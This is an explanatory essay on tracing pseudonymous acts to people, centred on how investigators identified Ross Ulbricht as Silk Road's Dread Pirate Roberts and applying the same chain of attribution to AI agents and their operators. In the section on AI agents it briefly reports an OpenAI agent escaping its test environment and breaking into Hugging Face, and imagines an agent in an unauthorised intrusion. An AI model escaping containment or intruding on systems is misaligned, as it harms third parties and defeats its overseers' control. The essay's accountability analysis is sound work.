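# Tracing a Pseudonym to a Person: The Silk Road Case and Accountability for AI Agents

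## What it means to trace an act to a person

Attribution means establishing which person or organisation is behind an act or an account. Police try to find out who sent a threatening letter, banks who made a fraudulent transfer, and governments who broke into their networks. This is harder online, where people act through accounts that do not have to carry their names. In one well-documented case, US investigators identified Ross Ulbricht in 2013 as "Dread Pirate Roberts", the pseudonymous head of the drug market Silk Road. The same task now arises for AI agents, which are software systems that send messages, browse websites and run code on behalf of someone the recipients or website operators may never see.

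### Silk Road

Silk Road was a website where thousands of vendors sold illegal goods, mostly drugs, between early 2011 and October 2013. Vendors also offered false identity documents and hacking software, and the site took a commission on purchases. The government put the drug sales at about $183 million, according to *United States of America v. Ulbricht* (2017), in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, upheld Ross Ulbricht's conviction. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleged in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces The Indictment Of Ross Ulbricht* (2014) that the site had served well over a hundred thousand buyers. On one day in September 2013, the site had nearly 13,000 listings for controlled substances and 169 for forgeries. A jury convicted Ulbricht on seven counts in February 2015, and the judge sentenced him to life in prison.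 President Donald Trump pardoned him in January 2025.

Tor hid where the site's users and servers were. It encrypts traffic and relays it through several computers in a worldwide network, which makes it very hard to learn the IP address (the number that routes data to a device) of whoever is at the other end. Bitcoin, a digital currency, hid who was paying, since its accounts contain no names. But the Bitcoin network also keeps a log of every transfer, called the blockchain, so the Second Circuit called Bitcoin "an anonymous but traceable digital currency".

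Dread Pirate Roberts used PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) to authenticate posts, signing them with a private key, which is a secret piece of data. Any user could check a signature against the matching public key. Because the public key never changed during the life of the site, readers could be confident that the same private key had signed every authenticated post, though they couldn't tell from the signatures who held it.

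### The links in the chain

Investigators therefore knew that whoever used the name Dread Pirate Roberts had created and managed the site, but not who that person was. According to the Second Circuit, agents from two federal offices looked into several people in 2012 and 2013 who might be that user, among them Ulbricht, Anand Athavale and Mark Karpeles. To attribute an act fully, investigators must link it to the account used to perform it, the account to a pseudonym, and the pseudonym to a named person, then prove that this person, and not someone else with access, did the act. The agents had completed only the first two steps.

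Each step needs its own evidence, because one can hold while the next fails. Suppose a hardware shop pays a forged invoice that arrived by email, and the email provider's logs show which account sent it. If a thief had the password that week, the account's regular user is the wrong person to pursue. If there was no thief, the regular user might be a trader known on a hobby forum by the pseudonym Kestrel, and the inquiry may well go no further if Kestrel never gave anyone a real name. Suppose a delivery address then leads to Dana Reyes, who is in fact Kestrel. If Reyes shares a laptop with a brother, and the invoice was sent from that laptop on an evening when Reyes was at work, the case against Reyes fails even though the ​name is right.

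Lin makes similar distinctions in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, a 2016 essay for the Hoover Institution. The answer to "who is responsible?" can be a machine, the person who pressed the keys, or the party that person acted for. Finding the machine does not identify its user, since someone may have stolen the login. Lin remarks that if John Doe's car killed a pedestrian, John Doe was not necessarily driving. A paper in the *Proceedings of a Workshop on Deterring Cyberattacks* uses slightly different categories: the owner of a machine, its physical location and the individual actually responsible. When a writer says that an attack "came from" somewhere, it is worth asking which of these the writer has established.

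Once a person has been identified, deciding on whose behalf they acted takes legal and political judgment as well as facts. In Lin's scenario, a Chinese citizen in Greece breaks into a US military computer. The intruder belongs to a Russian crime group whose head is a close friend of a Russian intelligence officer. Even if every fact were known, one could make a plausible case for blaming Greece, China, Russia or the crime group.

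In practice, investigators also skip links. In 2013 the security firm Mandiant traced a long espionage campaign to what it concluded was a unit of China's army. According to Lin, Mandiant was confident about the online personas of several of the hackers but far less certain of their real names. Its findings were enough to publicly accuse an organisation, but would hardly have been enough to put any one of the hackers on trial.

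The pseudonym used to run Silk Road, Dread Pirate Roberts, comes from a character in *The Princess Bride* whose name passes from one holder to the next. At trial, Ulbricht's lawyers conceded that he had created the site but disputed that he had run it throughout. An unbroken series of PGP signatures does not by itself prove that the same person was always in charge, because one person can hand a key to another.

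### Lead, warrant and verdict

How much evidence someone needs depends on what they want to do with it. A lead is enough evidence to justify investigating a person, but not to prove anything against them. The Maryland office had leads on Athavale and Karpeles, but eventually stopped pursuing both.

Beyond that point, US law sets formal thresholds. The government needs less proof for lighter intrusions on a person's liberty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* (2026). An officer may pat down someone's outer clothing for a weapon on "reasonable suspicion", while an arrest requires "probable cause". Legis1 describes probable cause as "a substantial chance or fair probability of criminal activity", and preponderance of the evidence as a probability above fifty percent. The Silk Road case passed through four thresholds.

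| Threshold | What it requires | What it supported in the Silk Road case |
|---|---|---|
| Certified relevance | A government lawyer certifies that the information is likely to be relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation | Orders to record the IP addresses in traffic to and from Ulbricht's home router |
| Probable cause | A fair probability of criminal activity | The warrant to search Ulbricht's laptop |
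| Beyond reasonable doubt | The highest standard in criminal law | The jury's verdict on seven counts |
| Preponderance of the evidence | More likely than not | The judge's finding, at sentencing, that Ulbricht had commissioned five murders, none of which is known to have happened |

The stage in the last row comes after the verdict but requires less proof than the verdict did. So a reader who learns that "a court found" something about Ulbricht needs to know at which stage the court found it.

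The government obtained the address records without a warrant, and the Second Circuit held that it did not need one. That ruling is no longer safe to rely on. The citation list in Syfert's *United States v. Ulbricht* includes a 2025 decision in which the same court relied on the Ulbricht opinion's treatment of sentencing but noted that the Supreme Court's *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) had abrogated the opinion on other grounds.

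The thresholds also don't correspond to agreed numbers. *Legal Standards by the Numbers*, a survey of judges, found that they attached widely varying percentages to probable cause and reasonable suspicion. So judges differ a good deal on how much certainty is required when an investigator has a name and wants permission to search. Their figures for reasonable doubt closely matched those that judges had given in studies from the late 1960s and early 1970s.

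### Accidental evidence and required evidence

Forensic scientists call the remnant of a past presence or activity a trace. *The Sydney Declaration* (Roux, Bucht and colleagues, 2022) treats the trace, whether physical or digital, as the basic object of forensic science. It also notes that traces are fragmentary and that information is lost between the event and the investigation. Investigators must reason backwards from an effect to the activities that could have caused it, so a trace usually narrows the possible explanations without reducing them to one.

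An incidental trace is evidence that someone left by accident. Investigators in the Silk Road case got Ulbricht's name from traces of this kind, which no rule required him to leave: early forum posts about the site and a job advertisement that gave a personal email address.

A required record, by contrast, exists because a rule or contract demands it. Examples include a bank's copy of a customer's passport and a hospital's log of who opened a patient's file. Somebody decided in advance what the record must contain, so an investigator knows where to ask for it and can hold someone to account if it is missing. But people also know about the record in advance, and a person who expects to be investigated can try to have it show somebody else's name. An old forum post is harder to control this way, since its author may have forgotten it or never thought it mattered.

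A lot of useful evidence falls between the two. Internet providers know which subscriber had which IP address because they have to deliver a service and bill for it. Lin points out that a provider may keep those records only briefly, or may share one address among many customers, and then it cannot name the subscriber. The blockchain holds the whole history of every coin, which prevents people from spending the same coin twice, but it holds no names. A rule that required perfect logs but no identity check would also produce a complete record without names.

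Lin similarly points out that fingerprints, DNA and the rhythm of a person's typing can show that the same individual carried out two intrusions, but they can identify that individual only if a database already connects them with a name. Investigators cannot build that database from forensic work on a single incident, so someone must have collected the names earlier.

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business, such as a bank, to verify who a customer is before or while serving them. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) describe the US rules as tying financial transactions to identifiable persons to detect money laundering and fraud. They see a close likeness between these rules and what they call "thin" identity for AI, which connects each action of an AI system to a human who can answer for it.

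### The same chain for an AI agent

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans and takes actions through tools such as browsers, email and code. Its operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and holds the account it runs on. The model vendor is the company that hosts the model and logs the agent's calls to it against an account. Some operators have no vendor because they run an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on their own machines.

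An audit trail is a time-ordered record of what an agent did, with which permissions and for whom. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) adds that any tampering should be evident and that the log should be detailed enough for investigators to reconstruct what happened.

With AI agents, the chain from act to person tends to break early, between the act and the account. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the evidence being split between the victim and the vendor. The victim sees the messages or network traffic but cannot tell from them which vendor's model was used or on whose account. The vendor has detailed logs for every account but cannot see what the agent did in the outside world.

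In one example from 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but the traffic gave it no standard way to find out which vendor to contact. OpenAI separately noticed anomalous activity in its test, and nobody knew whose agent it was until the two investigations connected.

An agent that states its own name is not much help either. Arbel and colleagues imagine an unauthorised intrusion in which the logs record an agent identifying itself as a particular build of Claude, Anthropic's model. If true, this identifies the manufacturer but not the user who gave the instructions.

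Businesses face the problem even when nothing has gone wrong. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), when a customer's agent approaches a company, the company does not know who the customer is, whether the customer authorised the agent, or how far that authority extends, and current sign-up procedures produce no evidence of any of this. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes a set of checks called "Know Your Agent", in which a firm would establish who operates an agent, which legal person ultimately stands behind it, and what evidence connects an action to a user's instruction.

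He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, reduce the requirement to two links, from the action to the agent and from the agent to "a definite legal principal", meaning a specific person or organisation. They describe a Chinese national system for this purpose and treat how often it records an identity as a design choice, with the options being never, once per session, once per call or with every message. More frequent records make more actions traceable, but they also make it easier to follow everything an agent does within a service, including harmless actions. They concede that "definite" does not mean "responsible", since the registered name may belong to a straw principal, a real person who is not actually responsible.

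These proposals would all require records, and there are two reasons to require them. First, Silk Road's investigators identified its founder from traces that nobody had been obliged to leave, and a more careful founder might have left none. Second, although Chocron and colleagues consider ordinary investigation sufficient for individual incidents, each one takes a separate inquiry across several organisations, and they expect agents to generate incidents faster than investigators can reconstruct them. Whether required records can identify the person behind an agent, as lucky evidence did in 2013, depends on how good that evidence was and on whether a record still leads to the right person when that person has tried to prevent it.

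## How a forum post led to Ross Ulbricht's name

Gary Alford, a criminal investigator at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, found Ross Ulbricht's name. Ars Technica's report of his testimony on 26 January 2015, *The incredibly simple story of how the gov't Googled Ross Ulbricht* (2015), and a New York Times profile, *The Tax Sleuth Who Took Down a Drug Lord* (Popper, 2015), describe the search. Alford could not trace Silk Road through Tor, so he asked how the site had found its first customers. People rarely come across a new Tor site by chance, so Silk Road's founder would have had to mention it somewhere they could read. "I figured it had to be on the regular Internet," Alford told the jury.

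### From the first mention to an email address

Alford searched Google for "Silk Road" and ".onion", the ending of every Tor site's address, and limited the results to pages from before 31 January 2011, when the market was just opening. The date limit was the most useful part of the search. By 2013 a great many people had written about Silk Road, most of whom had heard of it from someone else. Before February 2011, hardly anyone could have written about it except its founder, people the founder had told and perhaps a few very early visitors.

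The search led to a thread called "A Heroin Store" on Bitcointalk, a forum for Bitcoin users. One post quoted another, written on 29 January by a user called "altoid", who asked "Has anyone seen Silk Road yet?" Altoid compared the site to Amazon and pointed readers to a blog with instructions for reaching it. The post showed that altoid had known about Silk Road within days of its opening, but not that altoid ran the site, since a friend of the founder could have written the same thing.

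Altoid had also posted about Silk Road on Shroomery, a forum about mushrooms. It was the user's only post there, and The Daily Dot dates it to 27 January 2011. A third forum, Drugs-Forum, rejected altoid's post as spam. On each forum, altoid posed as someone who was just checking out the site. Someone who brings up a new shop on three forums is more likely to be promoting it than just curious about it. Alford now had reason to think that altoid wanted Silk Road to succeed, though he still didn't know altoid's real name.

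He then read everything else altoid had written. On 11 October 2011 the same user had posted an advertisement on Bitcointalk with the subject line "IT pro needed for venture backed startup", as Courthouse News reported from the trial. Altoid was looking for a lead developer for a Bitcoin company and asked applicants to write to a Gmail address made up of Ross Ulbricht's first and last names. Krebs on Security (2013) described the advertisement as a request for help running Silk Road, but the wording reporters quoted was about a Bitcoin startup, and only the username connected it to the January posts.

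Alford searched for the name and found a young man from Texas. Like Dread Pirate Roberts, this man admired the free-market economist Ludwig von Mises and the libertarian politician Ron Paul, according to Popper's profile, which the journalist Marcy Wheeler quotes in emptywheel's *The Heroic IRS Agent Story Should Raise More Questions about Silk Road*. The shared politics proved little, since Mises and Paul have many admirers and Bitcoin attracted a lot of them. The name was far more useful because an investigator can look it up in databases of addresses, border seizures and earlier cases, which would have had no entry for "altoid".

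The email address in the post did not prove that Ulbricht had written it, because anyone can type another person's address into a forum post. A prankster could have posted it, or a business partner who wanted Ulbricht to handle the applications. Motherboard's *The Google Search That Took Down Ross Ulbricht* reports that investigators later searched Ulbricht's email and confirmed that he had set up an account under that address, apparently the forum account.

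The published accounts disagree about which Bitcointalk post altoid had deleted. Popper says it was the one that gave the email address, and that Alford could read it only because another user had quoted it in a reply. The Ars Technica report says it was the January post about Silk Road. *Railroaded*, a history of the case by the campaign to free Ulbricht, also says Alford testified that he had found the January post only as a quotation. The January version is much better supported, because the campaign had a strong motive to look for faults in Alford's story but still agrees with Ars Technica's court reporter, while Popper was writing eleven months after the testimony.

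The difference affects how careful Ulbricht seems to have been. If Popper were right, Ulbricht would have noticed the dangerous post and tried to remove it. According to the testimony, he removed a post that didn't contain his name and left his email address on a public forum for about twenty months.

### The launch, not the pseudonym

All of these posts date from 2011, before the name Dread Pirate Roberts came into use. Courthouse News quotes a chat of 26 January 2012 in which a Silk Road staff member already used the name, and *Railroaded* dates its public announcement to 6 February. Alford's search therefore tied Ulbricht to the site's launch but not to the pseudonym, which nobody was using when altoid wrote.

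At trial, the defence built its case on this gap. According to the campaign, Ulbricht told a college friend, Richard Bates, on 11 November 2011, one month after the job advertisement, that he had handed Silk Road over to someone else. A founder could have written every post that Alford found whether he was about to give up the site or went on to run it for two more years.

### Three months without follow-up

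Early news coverage credited the FBI, whose complaint set out the case against Ulbricht. Techdirt's *FBI's Case Against Silk Road Boss Is A Fascinating Read* did not mention the IRS and implied that the FBI got his name from the job advertisement. PBS NewsHour's *The Web's biggest illegal drug marketplace is shut down by the FBI* (2013) also left out the IRS and guessed at other ways he might have been identified, such as through questions he had asked on the programming site Stack Overflow or his purchase of fake identity documents.

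Alford found the first altoid post on the last weekend of May 2013, according to Popper, and went through the rest of altoid's posts on the first weekend of June. That Monday he took Ulbricht's name to work at a Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) office in Manhattan, but his supervisors were not interested. Alford assumed at first that other agents had already found Ulbricht and ruled him out. He kept gathering evidence and entered Ulbricht in a DEA database of potential suspects, next to the aliases altoid and Dread Pirate Roberts, but he could not get the subpoenas and surveillance he wanted.

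Jared Der-Yeghiayan, the Homeland Security agent who had been investigating Silk Road for about two years, did not learn Ulbricht's name until about 10 September, according to a letter from prosecutors to the trial judge (US Department of Justice, *United States v. Ross William Ulbricht*, 2015). By then he had spent much of his time investigating Mark Karpeles, who owned the Bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox.

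Like Alford, Der-Yeghiayan had started by looking for the first public mention of Silk Road. But according to *Railroaded*, the earliest one he found was made on 1 March 2011 by a user called "silkroad", who referred readers to an ordinary website with directions to the market. The website's registration gave a false name, and the server belonged to a company that Der-Yeghiayan traced to Karpeles. He thought Karpeles had a motive, because Silk Road's customers needed bitcoins and Mt. Gox sold them. Some of Karpeles's websites also used the same software as parts of Silk Road.

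In mid-August, more than two months after Alford had Ulbricht's name, Der-Yeghiayan obtained a warrant to search Karpeles's email. The messages showed that Karpeles also ran a web-hosting business and that the website belonged to one of its customers. Evidence from Ulbricht's laptop later showed that he was that customer. The software was free and widely used, and any operator of a Bitcoin exchange would have had the same motive. The defence was presenting Karpeles as the real Dread Pirate Roberts, so prosecutors had an interest in clearing him, but they backed their account with an email in which the customer asked the hosting company for support.

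Both agents were in fact following Ulbricht. The March post led to two business records, a domain registration and a hosting account. The registration held an invented name, and the hosting company accepted Bitcoin, so a customer could pay without giving a real name. The January post led to an incidental trace, the job advertisement, which contained Ulbricht's real name.

A second background check finally got Alford a hearing. In early September he asked a colleague to run Ulbricht's name again, and this time the search returned a case from July. Homeland Security agents had seized a package at the Canadian border that contained nine fake identity documents and was addressed to Ulbricht's apartment in San Francisco. When they visited in mid-July, Ulbricht answered the door and they recognised him from the photographs, but they did not know he might be connected to Silk Road. A check in early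 June could not have found this case, because the agents had not yet visited.

Alford told Serrin Turner, a federal prosecutor on the case. Turner searched another database and found that Ulbricht lived very near a place from which Dread Pirate Roberts had logged in. The government then obtained its first order to record internet traffic on 16 September, and agents arrested Ulbricht on 1 October, three weeks after Der-Yeghiayan learned Ulbricht's name.

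### Why nobody acted on the name

Alford's explanation is that the other agencies did not listen to him. Prosecutors were not telling him about important developments, which he took as a reminder that the IRS ranked below the other agencies. He also thought investigators on technical cases looked down on simple methods, telling Popper that "people think they are too good to do the stupid old-school stuff." People briefed on the investigation supported this account to Popper, but Wheeler points out that only one of them had attended any of the meetings.

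Other evidence makes the explanation plausible. The campaign's history is partisan but cites case documents, and it describes Homeland Security offices in Chicago and Baltimore fighting over who led the investigation. In July 2013 the agencies met to coordinate their work, and Turner attended. Der-Yeghiayan named Karpeles as his main target, but the Baltimore officials did not mention that a colleague had met Karpeles's lawyers the day before. Alford had known Ulbricht's name for more than a month by then, but the campaign's account of the meeting does not indicate that anyone mentioned it.

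Wheeler suspects other motives, but this is conjecture, presented largely as a series of questions. One concerns how the FBI got into Silk Road's server in Iceland. Emptywheel's *A Remarkable Date for the Virgin Birth of the Silk Road* (2014) had drawn attention to copies of server files dated 6 June 2013, only days after Alford found the name and six weeks before the date the FBI gave for copying the server. The FBI maintained that it could lawfully break into the server because it did not yet know that an American was running it. If its legal case depended on not knowing this, Wheeler argues, officials had a reason to avoid hearing that Alford had found an American suspect.

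The early date may have an innocent explanation. According to *Opinion & Order* (Forrest, 2014), the trial judge's ruling on the defence's attempt to exclude the evidence, investigators had copied a different Icelandic server in the spring or early summer of 2013. But the judge did not examine how the FBI had found the main server, because Ulbricht had not claimed a privacy interest in it and so had no standing to challenge the search. The ruling therefore neither supports nor refutes Wheeler's suspicion.

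Wheeler also asks whether Carl Force, a DEA agent in Baltimore, kept colleagues from connecting the seized documents with Silk Road. Force secretly sold Dread Pirate Roberts inside information and offered to supply fake identity documents. Some of this took place between June and September 2013, while Ulbricht's name was in the DEA's database.

The case against Force also contains evidence to the contrary. The US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint* (2015) states that Force and the rest of the Baltimore task force knew Dread Pirate Roberts only by that name until 1 October 2013. *The 2 Federal Agent Embezzlement Complaint Excerpts* (2015) adds that on 27 September, after learning that an arrest was close, Force wrote to a prosecutor asking for the suspect's true name, which he apparently did not get. Force might have been covering up what he knew, but the simpler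 reading is that he had never seen Alford's entry.

Alford's role and the delay came out at the trial in January 2015, though Wheeler also doubted that the public record included them. Alford testified that he had made the search in June 2013, and the prosecutors dated the handover to September in their letter. The trial did not explain the three-month delay.

Ulbricht's campaign goes further than Wheeler and alleges parallel construction, in which investigators invent or arrange a presentable origin for evidence to hide its real source. On this theory, someone gave Alford the name in advance. The campaign argues that a web search was very unlikely to turn up the email address, and that journalists, extortionists and other agencies had tried for years and failed.

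That argument does not account for the date limit, which left Alford with very few results to search through. Der-Yeghiayan's discovery of the March post also shows that this kind of search could work. And if an agency had planted the name with Alford so that it could use it openly, it would have had little reason to ignore him for the next three months. The allegation would need evidence of an earlier source, and the improbability of the search is not evidence of one.

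### What Google handed over

Forrest lists the warrant for Ulbricht's Gmail account under 8 October 2013, a week after his arrest, so the search of the account did not lead to the arrest. Reports of the trial can give the impression that it did, and that the advertisement led to the search. Courthouse News wrote that the post had allowed Alford to obtain the warrant. The FBI did have some data from Google about the account before the warrant, as The Register (2013) reported the day after the arrest, but data about when and from where someone used an account reveals much less than the messages inside it.

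The warrant relied on more than the forum posts. Judge Forrest wrote that information from the searches of Silk Road's servers was "undoubtedly" part of the case for probable cause. The campaign disagrees with her on most other points, but it also maintains that Alford's discovery fell well short of probable cause.

The warrant let agents copy the whole account but listed what they could search it for: evidence of aliases, attempts to get false identification, travel, Bitcoin dealings and messages to co-conspirators. They could also look for samples of Ulbricht's writing to compare with anonymous texts, because Silk Road's administrator had distinctive habits of language. Ulbricht's lawyers objected that this was a general warrant, meaning an unlawful licence to rummage through someone's belongings. Forrest disagreed and compared it to a warrant that lets officers search a whole house for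 drugs.

The email account contained messages to a man who was renting out a house in Bastrop, Texas, and a journal on Ulbricht's laptop described going to Bastrop to grow psychedelic mushrooms for sale on Silk Road. Amazon receipts in the email account matched entries in an expense spreadsheet for the site, including an air filter for $89.54 and the laptop for $1,150. Some emails had transaction records attached from a Mt. Gox account that someone had opened under another name and used to convert bitcoins into nearly $2 million. The US Department of Justice reported that the IP addresses used to access the Mt. Gox account also traced to Ulbricht.

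According to *Silk Road Trial*, prosecutors could not show the jury any direct mention of Silk Road in Ulbricht's personal Gmail account. They used the emails mainly to confirm where the files on his laptop had come from. The defence claimed that the real Dread Pirate Roberts had broken into Ulbricht's computer and framed him. Receipts in the Gmail account made that harder to believe, because an intruder would have had to invent a spreadsheet that matched them item by item.

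## How investigators proved that Ulbricht was Dread Pirate Roberts

By mid-September 2013, investigators in New York had good reason to think that Ross Ulbricht had launched Silk Road. They still had to show that he was the person using the pseudonym Dread Pirate Roberts.

### Checks before the arrest

Customs officers had found the fake identity documents in a routine search, according to SC Magazine. Krebs on Security reported that one was a California driver's license with Ulbricht's photograph and true date of birth but a different name. The license was a stronger link to Ulbricht than the email address in the job advertisement, because whoever ordered it had supplied his photograph and had it sent to his home.

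Dread Pirate Roberts also wanted false papers and agreed to buy some from an undercover agent for $40,000 in bitcoins, according to the Second Circuit. But Silk Road's vendors sold forged documents to anyone who could pay, so Ulbricht might have been just a customer. He told the agents who visited him in July 2013 that "hypothetically" anyone could buy drugs or fake documents on a site called Silk Road, as Techdirt noted, but a great many people already knew that.

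Two clues concerned location. The FBI noted in its complaint that Dread Pirate Roberts had given times in Pacific Time, the time zone of Ulbricht and tens of millions of other people. The login that the prosecutor Serrin Turner had found near Ulbricht's home came from a San Francisco café, where any customer could have used the connection. Investigators could use these clues to test a suspect, since someone who lived in Boston would probably have matched neither, but they could not have got a name from them.

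Forrest's ruling lists five orders to record internet addresses that the government obtained between 16 and 20 September. The orders let investigators see which IP addresses Ulbricht's connection exchanged data with, when and for how long, but not what the data contained. Investigators started with his internet provider, then moved to his wireless router, and then to the devices that regularly connected to it. Each device had a MAC address, a unique identifier built into its network hardware. One MAC address in these orders appears again in the warrant for Ulbricht's Samsung laptop, so the orders also helped agents specify which machine to search.

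In *Declaration of Christopher Tarbell* (2014), Tarbell, who had been the FBI's lead agent on the case, explained that agents used the data to compare the times when Ulbricht appeared to be online with the times when Dread Pirate Roberts was active on Silk Road's forum. A single match is weak evidence. If an innocent suspect is online for a third of the day, one login by Dread Pirate Roberts would fall within that time by chance a third of the time, while ten independent logins would all do so about once in 59,000 tries. Real logins aren't independent, since people in the same city tend to be awake at the same hours, so ten chance matches would be more likely than that. Tarbell called the comparison corroboration and did not say how many matches there were.

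Meanwhile, the Homeland Security agent Jared Der-Yeghiayan had taken over "Cirrus", the account of a Silk Road staff member who was cooperating with the government. The account gave him access to a private chat between Dread Pirate Roberts and the site's employees. He could now ask Dread Pirate Roberts to do something at a chosen moment while other agents watched Ulbricht, a test that agents could not run with the address records alone.

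### The arrest in the library

On the morning of 1 October 2013, Tarbell obtained warrants to search Ulbricht's home and laptop. Later that day, agents saw Ulbricht enter a public library in San Francisco, and a few minutes later Dread Pirate Roberts came online in the staff chat. Der-Yeghiayan, writing as Cirrus, asked him to look at some messages that users had flagged, which required him to log in to the marketplace as well as the chat. Once he opened the page, Der-Yeghiayan signalled to another agent, and they arrested Ulbricht.

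The chat with Cirrus was open on Ulbricht's screen. He had also visited the flagged post and entered the site through a page called "Mastermind" that only Dread Pirate Roberts could use. A photograph released by prosecutors and published by Krebs on Security (2013) shows the laptop logged in as "Frosty". According to the government, this was the name of the only computer authorised to log in directly to Silk Road's server.

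The email address had shown only that someone connected Ulbricht with the user altoid. Agents arrested Ulbricht at the keyboard while Dread Pirate Roberts was carrying out a task that one of them had just set, which an impersonator elsewhere could not have faked. Arresting him while the laptop was open also helped because, if he had closed it, it might have locked and been very hard to read.

But the arrest could only establish who was using the pseudonym that afternoon, not who had used it in 2012. Ulbricht's lawyers did not dispute that he was running the site at the end.

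### Evidence for the earlier years

To prove that Ulbricht was Dread Pirate Roberts for the rest of the time the site ran, the government relied mainly on his laptop. Agents found on it the private PGP key that Dread Pirate Roberts had used to sign posts from the site's start to its finish. Only someone who held this key could have signed those posts, whereas anyone could have copied Ulbricht's email address. The key could have changed hands, though, so finding it on Ulbricht's laptop did not prove that he had signed every post.

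The laptop also held thousands of pages of chats with Silk Road employees, a journal, a task list, a copy of the site's database, and spreadsheets of its servers, expenses and profits. According to the Second Circuit, these covered the whole period in which Dread Pirate Roberts managed the site. One file contained the instructions Dread Pirate Roberts had given Cirrus for joining the staff chat. In the journal, Ulbricht predicted that someone would one day tell him about Silk Road without knowing that he had created it.

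Files like these can describe in detail who ran the site and when, but someone with access to the laptop could have written or altered them. The most persuasive files were therefore the ones that matched evidence from outside the laptop.

The wallet on Ulbricht's laptop held about $18 million worth of bitcoins, and the government used the blockchain to trace some 89% of them to Silk Road's servers in Iceland. An intruder who could invent a diary entry still couldn't rewrite the coins' public transaction history. Someone could have sent real Silk Road coins to Ulbricht's wallet to incriminate him, but they would have had to give up a fortune.

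A government expert also linked the payments for five supposed murders to wallets on Ulbricht's laptop. In a file on the laptop, Ulbricht wrote on 8 April 2013 that he had sent payment for four of them, which Dread Pirate Roberts had arranged in messages on the site. According to the defence, someone else was in charge of the site at that time.

Travel records provided another outside check. Dread Pirate Roberts told another user on 27 January 2012 that he was in Thailand, attracted by the "allure of a warm beach", and had mentioned beaches and jungles the day before. Ulbricht's Facebook account had an album titled "Thailand, February 2012", with a photograph of him in front of what looked like a beach and jungle. The site's administrator had also written on 30 October 2011 that he would be travelling soon, and Ulbricht's email held an itinerary for 15 November. The Thailand match is much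 more useful, both because it is more specific and because it dates from after Ulbricht had supposedly sold the site. The October message came before the supposed sale, so it fits either side's story.

Agents found crumpled handwritten notes in the bin in Ulbricht's bedroom. The notes were about improving Silk Road's system for rating vendors, and Dread Pirate Roberts had just announced such a change on the forum. Because the notes were on paper, nobody could have planted them by breaking into a computer.

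Agents also took two USB drives from the house. The FBI computer scientist Thomas Kiernan described examining one of them in the Southern District of New York's *United States of America v. Ross William Ulbricht* (2015), the transcript of one day of the trial. He worked on a copy, and checked that it was identical to the original by comparing their "hash" values, short codes calculated from the data. The drive held two encrypted files saved on 23 September 2013. Kiernan opened them with a password he had found on the laptop, and one contained the same Silk Road web pages as the laptop. If someone had planted those pages, they must have done it at least eight days before the arrest. Earlier planting was still possible, because a backup copies planted files along with genuine ones.

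### The defence that he had sold the site

Ulbricht's lawyers conceded that he created Silk Road but claimed that he sold it in 2011. They said the buyer lured him back near the end to take the blame and planted evidence on his laptop. They also pointed to two men whom investigators had suspected earlier.

The best evidence for a sale was that Ulbricht told his friend Richard Bates in November 2011 that he had sold the site. Bates, who had helped with the site's programming, testified for the government that he had believed Ulbricht at the time. In February 2013 Ulbricht wrote to Bates that he was glad Silk Road was "not [his] problem anymore".

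Prosecutors answered with a recovered chat from 9 December 2011 between Ulbricht and an adviser called "vj", short for Variety Jones. Vj asked whether anyone else knew that Ulbricht was involved in Silk Road. Ulbricht replied that two people did, "but they think I sold the site and got out". He added that they thought the sale had happened about a month earlier, which fits the conversation with Bates.

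On 15 January 2012, vj advised Ulbricht to change his username from "Admin" to Dread Pirate Roberts. The government argued that the two men chose a name known for passing from one person to another so that people would believe the site had a new owner. The dates make this plausible, and it would explain why Bates's honest testimony was wrong.

The answer to the sale defence depended on the chat being genuine. But a forger would have had to know what Ulbricht had told his friend Bates in private, and roughly when. The forger would also have had to produce the travel messages, a matching financial history and years of conversations with employees. A much simpler explanation is that Ulbricht lied to Bates.

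### Verdict, appeal and pardon

Ulbricht did not testify. His defence consisted mostly of cross-examining the government's witnesses, and the judge limited some of that questioning. She also barred two defence experts, one on Bitcoin and one on computer security, because the lawyers had named them only in the last days of a three-week trial and had not summarised the experts' opinions. The jury deliberated for about three and a half hours before convicting Ulbricht on 4 February 2015.

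Ulbricht's lawyer argued in *Brief for Defendant-Appellant* (Dratel, 2016) that the judge had wrongly kept out evidence of corruption among investigators, restricted the defence and allowed unlawful searches. He also challenged the life sentence, but he did not argue that the evidence was too weak to support a conviction. The Second Circuit called that evidence "overwhelming" and upheld the conviction and sentence on 31 May 2017.

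President Donald Trump pardoned Ulbricht in January 2025, freeing him after more than eleven years in custody. The pardon did not overturn any court's finding that Ulbricht was Dread Pirate Roberts.

### The law on recording addresses

The Second Circuit ruled that agents needed no warrant for the IP address records, relying on *Smith v. Maryland*. In that 1979 case, the Supreme Court held that people have no legitimate expectation of privacy in the phone numbers they dial, because they knowingly give those numbers to the phone company. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. The Second Circuit reasoned that internet users likewise give IP addresses to their providers.

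Ulbricht argued that recording traffic at his home router revealed when and how he used a computer there. He compared the recording to pointing a thermal camera at a house, which the Supreme Court had treated as a search in 2001. The judges answered that phone records also reveal when someone is at home. They acknowledged doubts about applying the old rule to modern technology but said only the Supreme Court could overrule it.

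The think tank CEI and other groups supporting Ulbricht asked the Supreme Court to put his case on hold at least until it had decided *Carpenter v. United States*. In that 2018 decision, the Court ruled that police conduct a search when they obtain days or months of a suspect's phone location records from a carrier, as NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains. After *Carpenter*, a company's possession of someone's data no longer settled whether police could get it without a warrant.

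The Court went further on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police looking for a bank robber had used a geofence warrant, which requires a company to identify phones in a certain area at a certain time. The Court held 6–3 that this was a search, even though the police had sought only two hours of data (ZwillGen, *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches*, 2026). Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

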